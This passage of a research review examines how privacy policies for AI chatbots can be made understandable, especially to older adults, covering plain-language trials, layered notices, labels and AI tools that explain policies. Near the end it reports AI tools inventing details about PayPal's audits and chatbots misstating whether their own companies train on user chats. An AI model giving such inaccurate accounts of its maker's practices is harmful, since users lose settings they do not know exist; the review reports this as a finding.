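Active verbs show who does what. Unlike "an election has been made", "you can turn this off" mentions the user. Belcheva, Ermakova and Fabian (2023) note in *Understanding Website Privacy Policies* that European guidelines recommend the active voice and warn against qualifiers such as "may" and "some". But before deleting "may" from a statement that a company may train on people's chats, an editor has to ask the company whether it does. The editor can cut phrases such as "we value your privacy", which are easy to read but don't describe what the company does.

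A company should put the main fact first because people stop reading early. In the NameDrop experiment, half of the older adults who opened the policy left within 24 seconds. Headings let readers skip to the part that answers their question. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* cites a 2006 report in which subheadings and standard formats made financial privacy notices much more readable.

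### Thirteen readers and two extracts

Rossetti, Cadwell and O'Brien (2020), in *The Terms and Conditions Came Back to Bite*, began with a focus group of four older people in Dublin, who found terms and conditions difficult. The researchers then edited two extracts about direct debits, one from a bank's website and one from an insurer's, according to web accessibility guidelines.

Twenty-five people took part in the experiment. Thirteen, with a mean age of 67, read one simplified extract and one original, in varying order, and answered four multiple-choice questions about each. The other 12, a control group, read two extracts of similar difficulty.

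The 13 readers averaged 3.08 correct answers out of 4 on both texts. They didn't rate the simplified text as more understandable or more helpful. Slightly more of them found it easier to read, but the control group showed a similar preference for the same extract, so something other than the wording may explain the preference. One participant liked a text because it was "better divided up".

Simpler wording may have affected how people would read the terms at home. Most said they would skim or read parts of either version. However, one woman said she would have to read the original several times, and others said they would skip it or give up.

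Plain language may still help, despite these results. The extracts had only 280 to 369 words, about a tenth as long as an average chatbot policy, so readers had little chance to get lost or tired. The researchers kept the original layout, although participants cared about layout. Most participants already knew about direct debits. The 74-year-old with the new blood pressure tablets has probably paid bills that way for decades, but she may never have heard of model training.

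Another weakness of the comparison is that the two extracts contained different terms, and all 13 readers got the same one in simplified form. If the questions about that extract were harder, they could have hidden a benefit from the plain language. The control group's comprehension scores might have shown whether they were harder, but the paper doesn't report them.

#### How large a benefit could the experiment have found?

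Each person read both texts, so the calculation depends on how much the gap between a person's two scores varied. Rossetti and colleagues give the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for each text (0.76 and 0.64) but not for the gap. To estimate it, one has to assume how closely the two scores were correlated. With a correlation of 0.5:

standard deviation of the gap = √(0.76² + 0.64² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.64) = 0.71

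standard error = 0.71 ÷ √13 = 0.20

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With 13 readers, that requires an effect of about 3.05 standard errors, or 0.6 points out of 4 (15 percentage points).

The detectable difference depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. It would be 0.84 points if they were unrelated, and 0.45 points with a correlation of 0.72, the figure found in a later study of consent forms. The calculation also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which is crude when only five scores are possible. But under any of these assumptions, the experiment would probably have missed an improvement of 5 percentage points. Its chance of detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points was about 50% with a correlation of 0.5, and roughly 70% with a correlation of 0.72.

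### Trials on privacy texts

Experiments with privacy texts have produced discouraging results, although none of the following focused on older adults.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend. These included clear titles, concrete examples, active language and better organisation, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. They concluded that none of the techniques "help inform respondents or affect their behavior" (quoted in a post by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

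One possible reason is that people rely on what they already believe about companies. The University of Chicago Law School also describes an experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler on Google's analysis of email content. Some participants read wording that lawyers would regard as authorising the practice, and others read wording that lawyers and a judge had found insufficient. Both groups thought they had authorised it, even though they found it creepy. Readers who think they already know what a policy says may pay little attention to clearer wording.

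In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 293 parents to one of six versions of a privacy policy for a children's learning app. Half the parents were between 31 and 40. Every version included the full policy, and two added short explanations in simpler language beside the key passages. Parents then took a six-question quiz and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

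When the policy was split into six highlighted sections, 30.6% of parents passed at the first attempt. Adding the simpler explanations to those sections did not raise the pass rate. The experiment had only about 50 parents per version, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The explanations also gave parents more to read. A policy written in plain language from the start might do better.

Three of the versions let parents consent regardless of their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented even after seeing their mistakes. None of these three versions had the simpler explanations, so the figure doesn't show whether better wording would have changed anyone's decision.

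### Contracts and medical consent forms

The most precise test of shorter words and sentences used the terms of an invented room-sharing website. It was one of six experiments in *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a report by the Behavioural Insights Team for the British government. The researchers recruited 2,442 people to match the UK population by age, sex and region, and gave each person one of four versions of the terms. One version used shorter words and sentences, which reduced the estimated reading grade from 13 to 8.5.

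Readers of the simpler version scored no better on average than readers of the original, with both groups answering about 3.1 of the eight questions correctly, even though they earned money for each right answer. Given the margin of error, an average gain of more than about 3 percentage points is unlikely.

The simpler version may have helped people with less education. Those with no qualifications beyond GCSEs, the exams English pupils usually take at 16, scored 16.9% higher with it than with the original. But the researchers looked at this group only after seeing the main results. The difference also disappeared when they included people with A-levels, the usual exams at 18, so the finding is worth testing again.

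A Google study by Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, found a small average benefit. The researchers used Gemini to simplify 31 texts and tested comprehension with 4,563 people. They aimed for 35% of participants to be 55 or over, but their main results combine all ages. Correct answers rose from 44.3% to 48.2%, with a gain of 14.6 points for biomedical research articles but only 3.5 for legal texts. If the benefit for bank terms were also 3.5 points, Rossetti and colleagues would have needed about 200 readers to detect it reliably.

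Revised medical consent forms have produced larger gains in understanding. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a form from a real stroke-prevention trial on 334 adults aged 18 to 90.

| Version | Words | Reading grade | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
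| Medium | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
| Short | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

For the medium version, the researchers removed repetition, shortened sentences and replaced words such as "reimbursed" with "getting paid back". They also added tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. The short version had a slightly lower reading grade than the medium one, but its readers scored 10 points lower. They did not do significantly better than readers of the original, and they were the most likely to want more information about the study's procedures.

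In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) rewrote four sections of a consent form for a colorectal cancer trial, changing only the text. They tested both versions on 192 adults aged 19 to 77. The average score rose from 9.15 out of 15 with the original to 10.53 with the rewrite. However, everyone read the original first and answered the same true-or-false questions both times, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

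Shorter forms may make less difference when people can also talk to staff. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) studied 4,229 people joining an actual HIV trial. Of those given the concise form, 80.2% understood why the trial assigned treatments at random, compared with 82% of those given the standard form. Neither this difference nor the difference in total scores was significant. The shorter form therefore saved reading time without a measurable loss of understanding.

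#### Did older readers gain as much?

Feinberg and colleagues found no significant difference in the benefit of plain language by age, reading skill or working memory. This doesn't support the idea that shorter sentences help people with weaker memories more, but the participants' average age was only 37. The estimate of how the benefit varies with age is also so imprecise that a 70-year-old could gain about two fewer correct answers than a 30-year-old, which would cancel the average benefit.

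In another experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team cut a mobile phone contract from 1,440 words to 700. The shorter contract did not significantly improve comprehension overall, and the effect did not differ significantly by age. The oldest age group in the analysis was 55 and over, so the results don't show whether people in their eighties would benefit.

These trials suggest that plain language helps most when the original is full of unfamiliar terms and the editor also cuts and reorganises the text. AI privacy policies contain some unfamiliar terms, such as "de-identified" and "affiliates", but much of their difficulty comes from conditions. An editor can explain "de-identified" in a few words, but if a company keeps chats for different periods depending on a user's settings, even a well-written explanation has to include all of those periods.

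### More confidence without more knowledge

Easier texts can make people feel better informed than they are. Readers of the shortened phone contract were significantly more confident that they understood it, although their scores had barely changed.

Another version of that contract had a summary table at the top. Its readers scored 7.3% higher than the control group on questions that the table answered and 6.9% lower on the rest. They trusted the company more, but their overall comprehension was no better. A company that chose the table's contents could gain trust while drawing attention away from its least popular terms.

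Feeling informed was also a poor guide to comprehension in the trial by Emanuel and colleagues. More than 93% of each group felt well or very well informed, even though those who read the original form got a third of the questions wrong. A company that asks users only whether a new policy is clear would therefore learn little about whether they understand it.

Simpler wording can also raise people's expectations. Rossetti and colleagues cite research by Van Boom and others which found that more readable insurance terms made consumers expect more cover. A similar effect from a chatbot's privacy policy could be harmful. If a friendly, simple policy led the woman with the tablets to expect stronger protection, she might disclose more about her husband, even though the company's practices had not changed. None of these trials tested what people would then tell a chatbot.

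The most serious risk of simplifying a text is that the editor removes something readers need. Feinberg and colleagues print one section of their consent form before and after editing. The simplified version leaves out the tumour biopsy, two scans and blood test that patients are asked to have in the original. Two oncologists had judged the simplified text accurate and complete, and another part of the form may have covered the procedures. But someone who read only this section would not know that joining the trial meant having a biopsy. A comprehension test wouldn't catch the omission unless it included a question about the biopsy.

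### Does precise wording have to be complex?

Evidence from rewritten contracts suggests that simpler words can often keep the same legal meaning, although lawyers sometimes defend complex wording on the grounds that they can't. In a 2023 study by the MIT team, 105 US lawyers read contract excerpts in both legal and plain English, as Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports. The lawyers found the plain versions easier to understand and remember. They recalled about 45% of the legal wording and more than 50% of the plain wording, according to MIT News. Another group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable and more likely to be signed by clients.

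The drafting specialist Ken Adams, who also favours clearer contracts, criticises this study in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams on Contract Drafting). He points out that the legal versions used rare words that few lawyers would miss. One of them, "scienter", appeared in only 13 contracts filed with the US financial regulator over 60 days, while "negligence" appeared in 3,742. Based on a published pair of excerpts, he also suspects that the study left out stock phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which many lawyers believe have a special legal effect and would be reluctant to give up.

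Adams also has a point about enforceability. If two texts mean the same thing, they should be equally enforceable, so the lawyers' ratings add little. The ratings also can't show how a court would interpret the plain version. The study is still good evidence that lawyers can understand plain wording and don't object to it, but it doesn't show how to handle technical terms.

An editor can usually keep a technical term that has a settled legal meaning and explain it in the next sentence, though this makes the text longer. An editor can also put conditions in separate sentences. "We delete your chats after 30 days. We keep them longer if the law requires it" is as precise as a single sentence with the exception in the middle.

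Much of the difficult wording in privacy policies is imprecise. Belcheva and colleagues explain that vague statements let a company change what it does with data without updating its policy. When a company writes that it "may" share "some" information, a plain version would have to say what it shares and when. The company's lawyers may prefer not to make that commitment, but their objection has more to do with losing flexibility than with losing precision.

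A thorough rewrite can still pass legal review. A university ethics board checked that the two simplified forms in the trial by Emanuel and colleagues complied with regulations. Two drug companies, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, have since adopted parts of the medium version in their own templates. For a privacy policy, a lawyer could list every condition and exception in the original before the editor starts, then check that the new version includes each one.

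## Do short notices, labels, pictures or speech work better?

Short notices help most when they put a few important facts on a page people are already looking at. They help less, and can do harm, when readers have to click to see those facts. The largest trials tested terms for shopping, insurance and social networks on British adults of all ages. The closest evidence on AI assistants comes from ten computer science students. None of these experiments gives separate scores for people in their seventies or eighties.

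### The British trials

The Behavioural Insights Team, whose trial of shorter words and sentences found no benefit on average, tested several other formats in 2018. Participants saw a page from an invented company, answered eight multiple-choice questions about it, and earned about 10p for each correct answer. In every trial, a control group saw a typical design. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

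| What people saw | Format tested | Correct answers, typical design | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms for buying a T-shirt (1,812 people) | Full terms in a scrolling box | 42% | +11 points |
| Terms for buying a T-shirt | Summary with icons | 42% | +14 points |
| Terms for buying a T-shirt | Question-and-answer summary | 42% | +15 points |
| Privacy policy of a price comparison site (1,867 people) | Layered summary | 42% | −2 points, within chance |
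| Privacy policy of a price comparison site | Just-in-time messages | 42% | +4 points |
| Privacy policy of a price comparison site | Summary with icons | 42% | +3 points |
| Privacy policy of a social network (1,867 people) | Icons throughout | 39% | −3 points |
| Privacy policy of a social network | Stories about a user called Sam | 39% | −1 point, within chance |
| Privacy policy of a social network | Boxes for opting in or out | 39% | −2 points, within chance |
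| Terms of a room-sharing site (2,442 people) | Worked examples | 39% | +1 point, within chance |

Even with the best of these formats, people got more than four in ten questions wrong. They knew they would be asked questions, so someone signing up at home would probably learn less.

### Layered notices

A layered notice starts with a short statement of the main points, which should take seconds to read, and links to fuller detail. It works only if the company chooses the right points for the first layer and readers click when they need more.

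In the price comparison trial, the layered summary was a list of seven headings at the bottom of a pet insurance form. People had to click each heading to see the text under it. The control group saw similar information in an ordinary paragraph, so the main difference was that reading all of the layered version took seven clicks. The Behavioural Insights Team thinks this extra effort explains why the layered version did no better.

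A first layer that contains facts instead of headings might work better. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested this kind in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (2008). They gave each of 749 internet users one of 15 versions of real companies' policies, with the company's name changed to "Acme". The layered versions had a one-screen overview that linked to the full policy. People answered questions faster with these than with ordinary policies, but they were less accurate on topics missing from the overview.

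One question was whether the company linked to a form for leaving its marketing email list. Of those who saw Microsoft's layered notice, 18% answered correctly, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers. With a layered notice the researchers made for the publisher O'Reilly, 92% were right. Few people seem to have gone past the first screen, so a layered notice probably informs readers no better than its overview does.

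Readers can miss an answer that an overview only implies. IBM's overview mentioned that people could turn off cookies, the small files that websites store on a computer, but did not directly state that the site used them. When asked whether the site used cookies, 69% of the overview's readers answered correctly, compared with 86% of those who read IBM's ordinary policy.

Companies can get more people to open the full policy by telling them how long it takes to read. In another trial by the Behavioural Insights Team, with 1,832 people, a "5 min read" tag and a matching sentence raised the share who opened a shop's privacy policy from 16% to 33%. But an average chatbot policy takes about 14 minutes to read, and xAI's policies take about 24. The team did not test whether showing a longer time would put people off.

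### Just-in-time notices

A just-in-time notice is a short message that appears just before data is collected or used. On the pet insurance form, as people typed each detail, a text box popped up to explain what the company would do with it. Scores rose by about 4 points.

However, the clearest improvement was on questions about terms the messages had not covered, and people who saw the messages were no more likely to open the full policy. The Behavioural Insights Team suggests the pop-up messages made people more careful in general. This may be right, but it means the higher score is weak evidence that people learned from the messages themselves.

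An insurance form has a box for each detail, so the company knows which notice to show, but a chatbot's software has to work out whether a user's message contains something sensitive. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a privacy panel in a copy of ChatGPT's interface with ten computer science students. In the second of two sessions, the panel appeared when a student tried to send a message with certain personal details, such as a name or phone number. It offered to mask them and had shortcuts to the settings for model training and the chatbot's memory.

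No students used either setting without the panel, but five used at least one with it, and four of those five opted out of training. Every student had the session without the panel first, so practice may have contributed, but the panel is a more likely explanation for a change from none to five.

Another student said she would opt out of training but left it on after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's own. So even a good notice that leads someone to a setting can have no effect if the company describes the setting persuasively.

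The panel detected six kinds of detail and was designed to leave out others, including health and financial information. Four students noticed or suspected that it had missed something sensitive, but did nothing about it. Only one student removed details that the panel had not flagged. The 74-year-old woman's message contains no name, number or address, so this panel would not have appeared. If she was used to seeing it, she might have taken its absence as a sign that the message was safe to send.

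In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), the same researchers tested what the students remembered by asking them, at least a week after the second session, how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. All ten mentioned masking details, up from three before the study. Only one mentioned opting out of training, down from two, although the panel had included a button for it. The question was open-ended, so some students may have known about the setting without listing it. Most had practised masking during the tasks, which may be why they remembered it.

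### Question-and-answer summaries

A question-and-answer summary briefly answers a few questions that people are likely to have. In the T-shirt trial, the summary had four questions, on topics such as returns, and produced the largest gain in the table.

The question format probably added little. People in the control group had to click a link to see the terms. Putting the full terms on the page in a scrolling box raised scores by 11 points, nearly three-quarters of the summary's gain. The summary also had icons, and a similar summary with icons but no questions did almost as well. Most of the benefit may have come from showing people information they would not otherwise have opened.

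Readers scored 80.7% higher than the control group on the terms in the summary and no lower on the others. In the phone contract trial, by contrast, the summary table reduced knowledge of the terms it left out. The Behavioural Insights Team considered the phone contract one of the more complicated texts it tested. A chatbot's policy is probably more like that contract than the rules for returning a T-shirt, so a summary of it could well reduce knowledge of the terms it leaves out.

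A summary also doesn't help people whose questions it leaves out. If it explains training and deletion but not who can read chats, the woman with the tablets still has to search the full policy.

### Standard tables and labels

A standard label puts the same facts in the same places for every company, so a person who has learned to read one can read them all and compare products. The best-known example is the privacy "nutrition label", a simple table that Lorrie Cranor's group at Carnegie Mellon University modelled on the labels on food packets. After a laboratory study with 24 people, the group compared a standard table and two shorter variants with ordinary and layered policies in an online study of 789 people. People were faster and more accurate with the standard formats, and enjoyed using them more.

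McDonald and colleagues tested an earlier standard format, a report with bullet points and fixed wording, and found that its advantage depended on the policy it replaced. When asked about marketing emails, 33% of readers answered correctly with Disney's ordinary policy and 85% with the standard report. Disney's policy had 6,329 words, with the relevant link buried in the middle, while the report had 880. O'Reilly's policy had only 928 words, and the report on it had 1,843. For O'Reilly, 93% answered correctly with the ordinary policy and 79% with the report. Only about 40 to 60 people saw each version, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a standard format helps less when it is longer than the original.

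Apple and Google show privacy labels in their app stores before people install an app, which is a sensible time to compare products, but the labels are easy to miss. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which putting a privacy policy in the app store was not enough for people to notice it. Someone who uses ChatGPT in a web browser doesn't go through an app store, and a son who installs an app for his mother may be the only one to see its label.

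Accuracy is a more serious problem, because developers fill in these labels themselves. Georgiou and colleagues checked apps' privacy policies, not their labels, but a developer who leaves a tracker out of a policy could easily leave it out of the label too. A mistake in a label may also mislead people more, because a plain "No" beside "Shared with other companies" looks more definite than a vague paragraph.

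### Icons, stories and illustrated steps

Icons let people spot a topic before they read about it. They helped slightly on the insurance form, which had seven icons, each beside a short text. In the social network's policy of about 1,900 words, icons in the headings, contents list and text lowered scores by 3 points. The Behavioural Insights Team suspects the icons were too many and too complicated for such a dense document.

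The insurance icons also made people trust the company less and lose some interest in its product. The just-in-time messages used the same text but did not have this effect, so the pictures may be responsible. One icon contained a pound sign, which may have made it clearer that the company could earn money from people's data. If so, people lost trust because they understood this. The loss of trust also gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such icons.

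An AI company would have particular trouble with icons because model training has no familiar symbol. A picture of a brain or a robot could mean many things, so it would need a caption, and readers would get most of the meaning from the caption.

Stories and examples meant to make rules concrete had mixed results. The social network's policy used boxes to show how its terms would affect a character called Sam, but these did not improve scores. Worked examples on the room-sharing site raised scores by 9.6% on the terms they illustrated, but not on the test as a whole.

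Illustrated steps and videos are meant instead to help people carry out a task. Participants in Bonilla and Martin-Hammond's study asked for pictures of each step, but the British trials did not test this. A fair test would measure whether people managed to turn off training, which they could do without being able to answer questions about the policy. The pictures would also have to match the screen. The steps differ between ChatGPT's website and its phone app, so OpenAI would need at least two sets and would have to replace them whenever the menus changed.

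### Spoken notices

A speaker without a screen can play a short notice during set-up, when someone first uses a feature, or on request. Speech could reach people who can't read small type and never open the phone app. None of the experiments described here measured how well people understood a spoken notice.

Speech has some limits. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, an average chatbot policy would take 22 minutes to hear, compared with 14 minutes to read. Listeners can't glance back at an earlier sentence or skip to a heading, so a rule with several conditions strains working memory more than it does in print. Other people in the room can hear the notice too. If a relative sets up a smart speaker while the older person is out, that person may never hear the notice.

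A study of Echo Show users by Cuadra and colleagues offers a small hint about how seeing privacy information differs from hearing it. Four of the five participants saw privacy cards on a screen. The fifth, a 67-year-old man with low literacy, took part without a screen, so the interviewer described the cards to him. Seeing the cards laid out prompted the other four to reconsider earlier answers, a prompt he did not have. Because he was the only listener, the study cannot separate the effect of speech from that of his own views or his shorter interview. Older adults with low literacy have the most to gain from spoken notices, so it would be worth studying how to make them work.

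### What people say they want

Much of the research with older adults is about which designs they prefer. For *Informed adoption of smart products* (2024), researchers interviewed people aged 50 and over and asked them to compare several privacy policy designs for smart-home products. The paper recommends that companies start planning how to explain privacy when they begin developing a product. Vaidya intended the guidelines in the MIT thesis to help companies design both the devices and the notices, so that more older people would adopt the devices.

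Saka and Das (2025) studied older adults and internet-connected health devices. Only about 14% felt confident in the existing protections, and some found the data-sharing policies confusing. Saka and Das recommend simpler interfaces and notifications that appear as a device uses data. These recommendations fit what the older adults described, but they are not based on a trial.

People's preferences matter because they are unlikely to read a notice they find patronising or ugly, but preferences are a poor guide to comprehension. In the study by McDonald and colleagues, people disliked all the formats about equally, even though some led to many more correct answers than others. In the price comparison trial, people's confidence that they had understood the policy was almost unrelated to their scores.

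The most detailed recent work on AI products is also about preferences. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people aged 25 to 74, only two of them 55 or over, for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Twenty then sketched the notices they would like. All 20 included something fixed, such as a label, and eight also wanted a feature they could question or expand. Participants generally preferred a brief summary before signing up and more detailed controls afterwards.

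Some of the sketches had a badge or banner that would always show whether training was on. This could help an older person who can't remember what they chose, or who doesn't know what a relative chose for them. Another participant wanted a warning every time the app opened, like the one on a cigarette packet. People would see that warning often, but they might learn to dismiss it without reading it. Eight of the 21 participants doubted that what companies publish is true, and a better layout would do little to change their minds.

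### One fact in four formats

Suppose an AI company, with practices similar to those of OpenAI and Google, explains who can read chats as follows:

> Our staff and contractors read some chats to check for misuse and to improve the assistant. If you turn off training, they will not read your chats to improve it, but they may still check them for misuse. If they have read a chat, we keep it for up to three years, even if you delete it.

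The table shows how the company might put this into four shorter formats.

| Format | Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Layered notice | "People may read some of your chats. See who, why and how long we keep them." | The reasons, the setting and the three years, unless the reader clicks |
| Label row | "Chats read by people: Some" | Who reads them, why, what the setting changes and the three years |
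| Just-in-time message | "People who work for us may read this chat. Leave out anything you want to keep private." | The reasons, the setting and the three years |
| Spoken sentence | "People who work for us may read or listen to some of what you say." | The same details, and any text to look back at |

The layered notice is the only one that keeps the whole explanation, but most readers would probably see just its first line. The label row is best for comparing chatbots, if every company means the same thing by "some". It would do little for someone who has already chosen a chatbot and wants to know how to stop people reading their chats.

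The just-in-time message is the one the woman with the tablets is most likely to see before she sends her question. But the software would have to detect that dizziness and dementia are sensitive topics, or show the message to everyone, including people asking for a recipe. The message's advice is also hard for her to follow, because she could leave out her husband's diagnosis but not the two medicines she is asking about.

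All four are accurate, but they all leave out the exception that could matter most to her later. If she read the message, sent her question anyway and deleted the chat the next day, she would have no reason to suspect that the company might keep it for three years. The company could add a second message beside the delete button: "If our reviewers have read this chat, we keep a copy for up to three years." She would then learn about the exception when she went to delete the chat, but too late to take back what she had typed.

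## Can an AI system explain the policy reliably?

An AI system can usually explain a fact that a privacy policy states clearly in one place. It is less reliable when the answer is spread over several sections or missing, which is when people most need help. It can also give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose the 74-year-old with the new blood pressure tablets asks such a tool, "If I delete a chat, is it gone?" The tool first fetches the company's privacy policy and, ideally, the help pages that fill in its details. It splits the text into passages, then turns her question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It uses these numbers to look for the passages closest in meaning to her question, so her word "gone" can lead to a passage about "retention". A language model then writes an answer from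 the best matches. A good tool also shows the sentence the answer is based on so that she can check it.

Some tools skip the search and give the model the whole policy.

### PRISMe and its 22 users

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, describe PRISMe, a Chrome extension that fetches a website's privacy policy when someone visits the site. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rates the policy, and the extension shows a green, yellow or red smiley. Users can open a list of the main problems or ask questions in a chat, by typing or speaking. They can also choose how long and how technical the answers are.

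In two German cities, the researchers recruited 22 people aged 18 to 64 who rarely or never read privacy policies. After a demonstration, participants used PRISMe to examine a news site and PayPal, to choose between four online bookshops with identical prices, and to explore websites they chose themselves. These tasks took half an hour on average.

All participants felt that the simpler language helped them understand the policies, and all but two praised the quick overview. The chat worked despite typing mistakes, and its suggested questions helped people who didn't know what to ask. But four participants were confused when a site with a green smiley also had a warning. Six could not tell how the tool arrived at its ratings, and six wanted links to the relevant passages.

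The study did not test comprehension or include a comparison group that read the policies without help, so it shows only that people felt better informed. Readers of the shortened phone contract also felt better informed, though they had learned little more.

In an earlier report on the same study, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) found faults in 60 of the chat's 368 answers (16%). The researchers later built a version that searches for relevant passages and declines to answer if it finds too little support. They tested it on 339 of the original questions, leaving out those that depended on earlier messages.

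| Fault | First version, 368 answers | Search version, 196 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete because the tool fetched only part of the policy | 13 | 0 |
| Missed links or steps because the tool saw only plain text | 4 | 1 |
| Invented information | 5 | 0 |
| Repeated the company's reassuring language | 12 | 0 |
| Left out relevant information | 12 | 5 |
| Too general | 8 | 2 |
| Misunderstood the question | 4 | 0 |
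| Seemed to contradict itself | 2 | 2 |
| Drew a wrong conclusion from the right passage | 0 | 1 |

The search version declined the other 143 questions. This was reasonable for 87 of them, because the policy had no answer or only a vague one. For the other 56, the tool had not fetched or found the relevant text, or the question required reading the whole policy. The tool correctly answered 185 (73%) of the roughly 252 questions that could be answered from the policies. Declining is safer than guessing, but users would still have to read the policy for about a quarter of these questions.

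The researchers had also made sure that PRISMe could read the websites they assigned. It correctly retrieved the policies of 67 of the 100 most visited sites in Germany.

### What accuracy tests have found

*Assessing ChatGPT's Efficacy in Interpreting Privacy Policies* describes an early test of ChatGPT-4 on 102 privacy policies. ChatGPT's versions were easier to read than the originals for 56 policies, but some were harder to read. The model is now old, and this result doesn't show whether its versions were accurate.

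In a 2025 conference paper, *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, Mori, Ito and colleagues tested how accurately AI models and people answer questions about a privacy policy. They wrote a policy for an invented step-counting app and four versions with deliberate flaws. They asked three models from 2024 seven questions about each version, and asked 449 people in Japan the same questions after each person had read one version. On average, people answered 63% of the questions correctly and the three models about 80%. The paper gives 85.2% for the models, but its detailed results show that this is the average for GPT-4o alone.

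One version of the policy listed the data and the purposes separately, without connecting them. When asked which data the company used for which purpose, a reader should have answered that the policy didn't make this clear. Only 6.5% of the people who read this version gave that answer, and none of the models did in ten attempts each. GPT-4o and Claude matched every kind of data with every purpose.

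Mori and colleagues wanted to know whether companies could use models instead of people to check that a policy is clear. Their results suggest that models can detect some confusing passages but would miss others. For example, many people had trouble with the term "ISO 27001 certification", but the models did not. A company that relied on a model's score could approve a policy full of terms its customers don't know.

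*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps, including ChatGPT. When GPT-5.2 checked whether the policies contained information that European law requires, it scored up to 94% on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and omissions. It was much worse at finding contradictions. With a short, simple prompt, it flagged 44, of which only four were real. When the prompt defined a contradiction precisely, it flagged 19, of which five were real.

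The simple prompts were meant to imitate someone with little expertise. Both models did considerably worse with these prompts than with expert prompts on a more detailed check of the European requirements. An older user who types "Is this safe?" would give the model even less guidance.

Aryal and colleagues also gave the models ten older policies that experts had labelled. The models found about 71% of what the experts had marked about data collection and data sharing. Not every difference was a mistake, because experts also disagree with one another. But if a tool misses a passage about data sharing, its answers will leave out that information.

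A more structured system may explain policies more reliably. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (Kalvakuntla, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a policy into clauses, sorts them into fixed categories and links each explanation to a clause. It scored 0.76 out of 1 for identifying what the clauses covered, compared with 0.68 for a language model that only summarised. The paper also reports that the system improved users' comprehension, but this is weak evidence because it gives no scores, ages or number of participants.

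People, including researchers, also make mistakes when reading policies. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compares human and AI answers about shops' policies. The researchers overlooked one statement because the policy was divided into 26 expandable menus, and they missed a retention period because it was in the introduction. An imperfect tool could still be useful if it found such passages more often than its users would.

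### How an answer goes wrong

A tool might answer the woman's question about deletion with "OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days." This is usually true, but OpenAI may keep material for longer if, for example, it has banned the account or received a subpoena. If the tool shows the source sentence, she can confirm the 30-day figure, but she won't see the details of the exceptions, which are further down the policy. To be safe, the tool would have to search specifically for exceptions before answering.

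A tool can also explain the wrong document. The man in Manchester whose daughter sent him OpenAI's American policy would get an accurate explanation of terms that don't apply to him. Titles don't always help, because OpenAI's list of help articles, *Privacy and policies*, has two called "Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates", one for Europe and one about changes from January 2024. Even with the right country's policy, the available controls depend on the user's plan and account type, according to another OpenAI help page. A careful tool would ask about these before answering.

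Outdated policies can also lead to wrong answers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy ruled out training on users' conversations unless the user opted in or reported the material, or the company had flagged the conversation for a safety review. Anthropic now trains on consumer chats by default. It keeps old policies online and has marked the February 2025 version as replaced, but a tool that extracts only the main text could miss that notice and tell a Claude user that there is no training setting to turn off.

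Guesses are the hardest errors to notice. When a participant asked about PayPal, PRISMe gave a plausible answer that began with "Yes" and said the company underwent external audits of how it anonymised data, although the policy gave no such details.

### When a company's assistant explains the company's policy

The woman with the tablets would probably ask ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* describes a "Privacy Center" in ChatGPT as one place to manage settings and learn about protections. Anthropic publishes summaries of changes to its policy. The Privacy Center and the summaries may make information easier to find, but neither company describes them as a way for people to ask about the policy in their own words.

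She can still type her question into the ordinary chat. But OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that users "should not rely on the factual accuracy" of what its models produce, and it makes no exception for answers about the policy itself.

In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno asked older and newer chatbots from four companies the same questions in late 2025 and compared the answers with the companies' documents. According to GPT-4o, OpenAI trained on conversations only if users opted in. According to GPT-5, OpenAI might do so unless they opted out, which matches the company's policy. Someone who believed GPT-4o would have had no reason to look for the opt-out setting. DeepSeek's older model answered that the company did not train on users' data, while its newer model confirmed that it did and gave an email address for opting out.

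Aaronson and Moreno could not establish whether the chatbots' answers were accurate in general. They also say both OpenAI models gave answers denying that the company trains on personal data, but the GPT-5 answer they quote contains no such denial.

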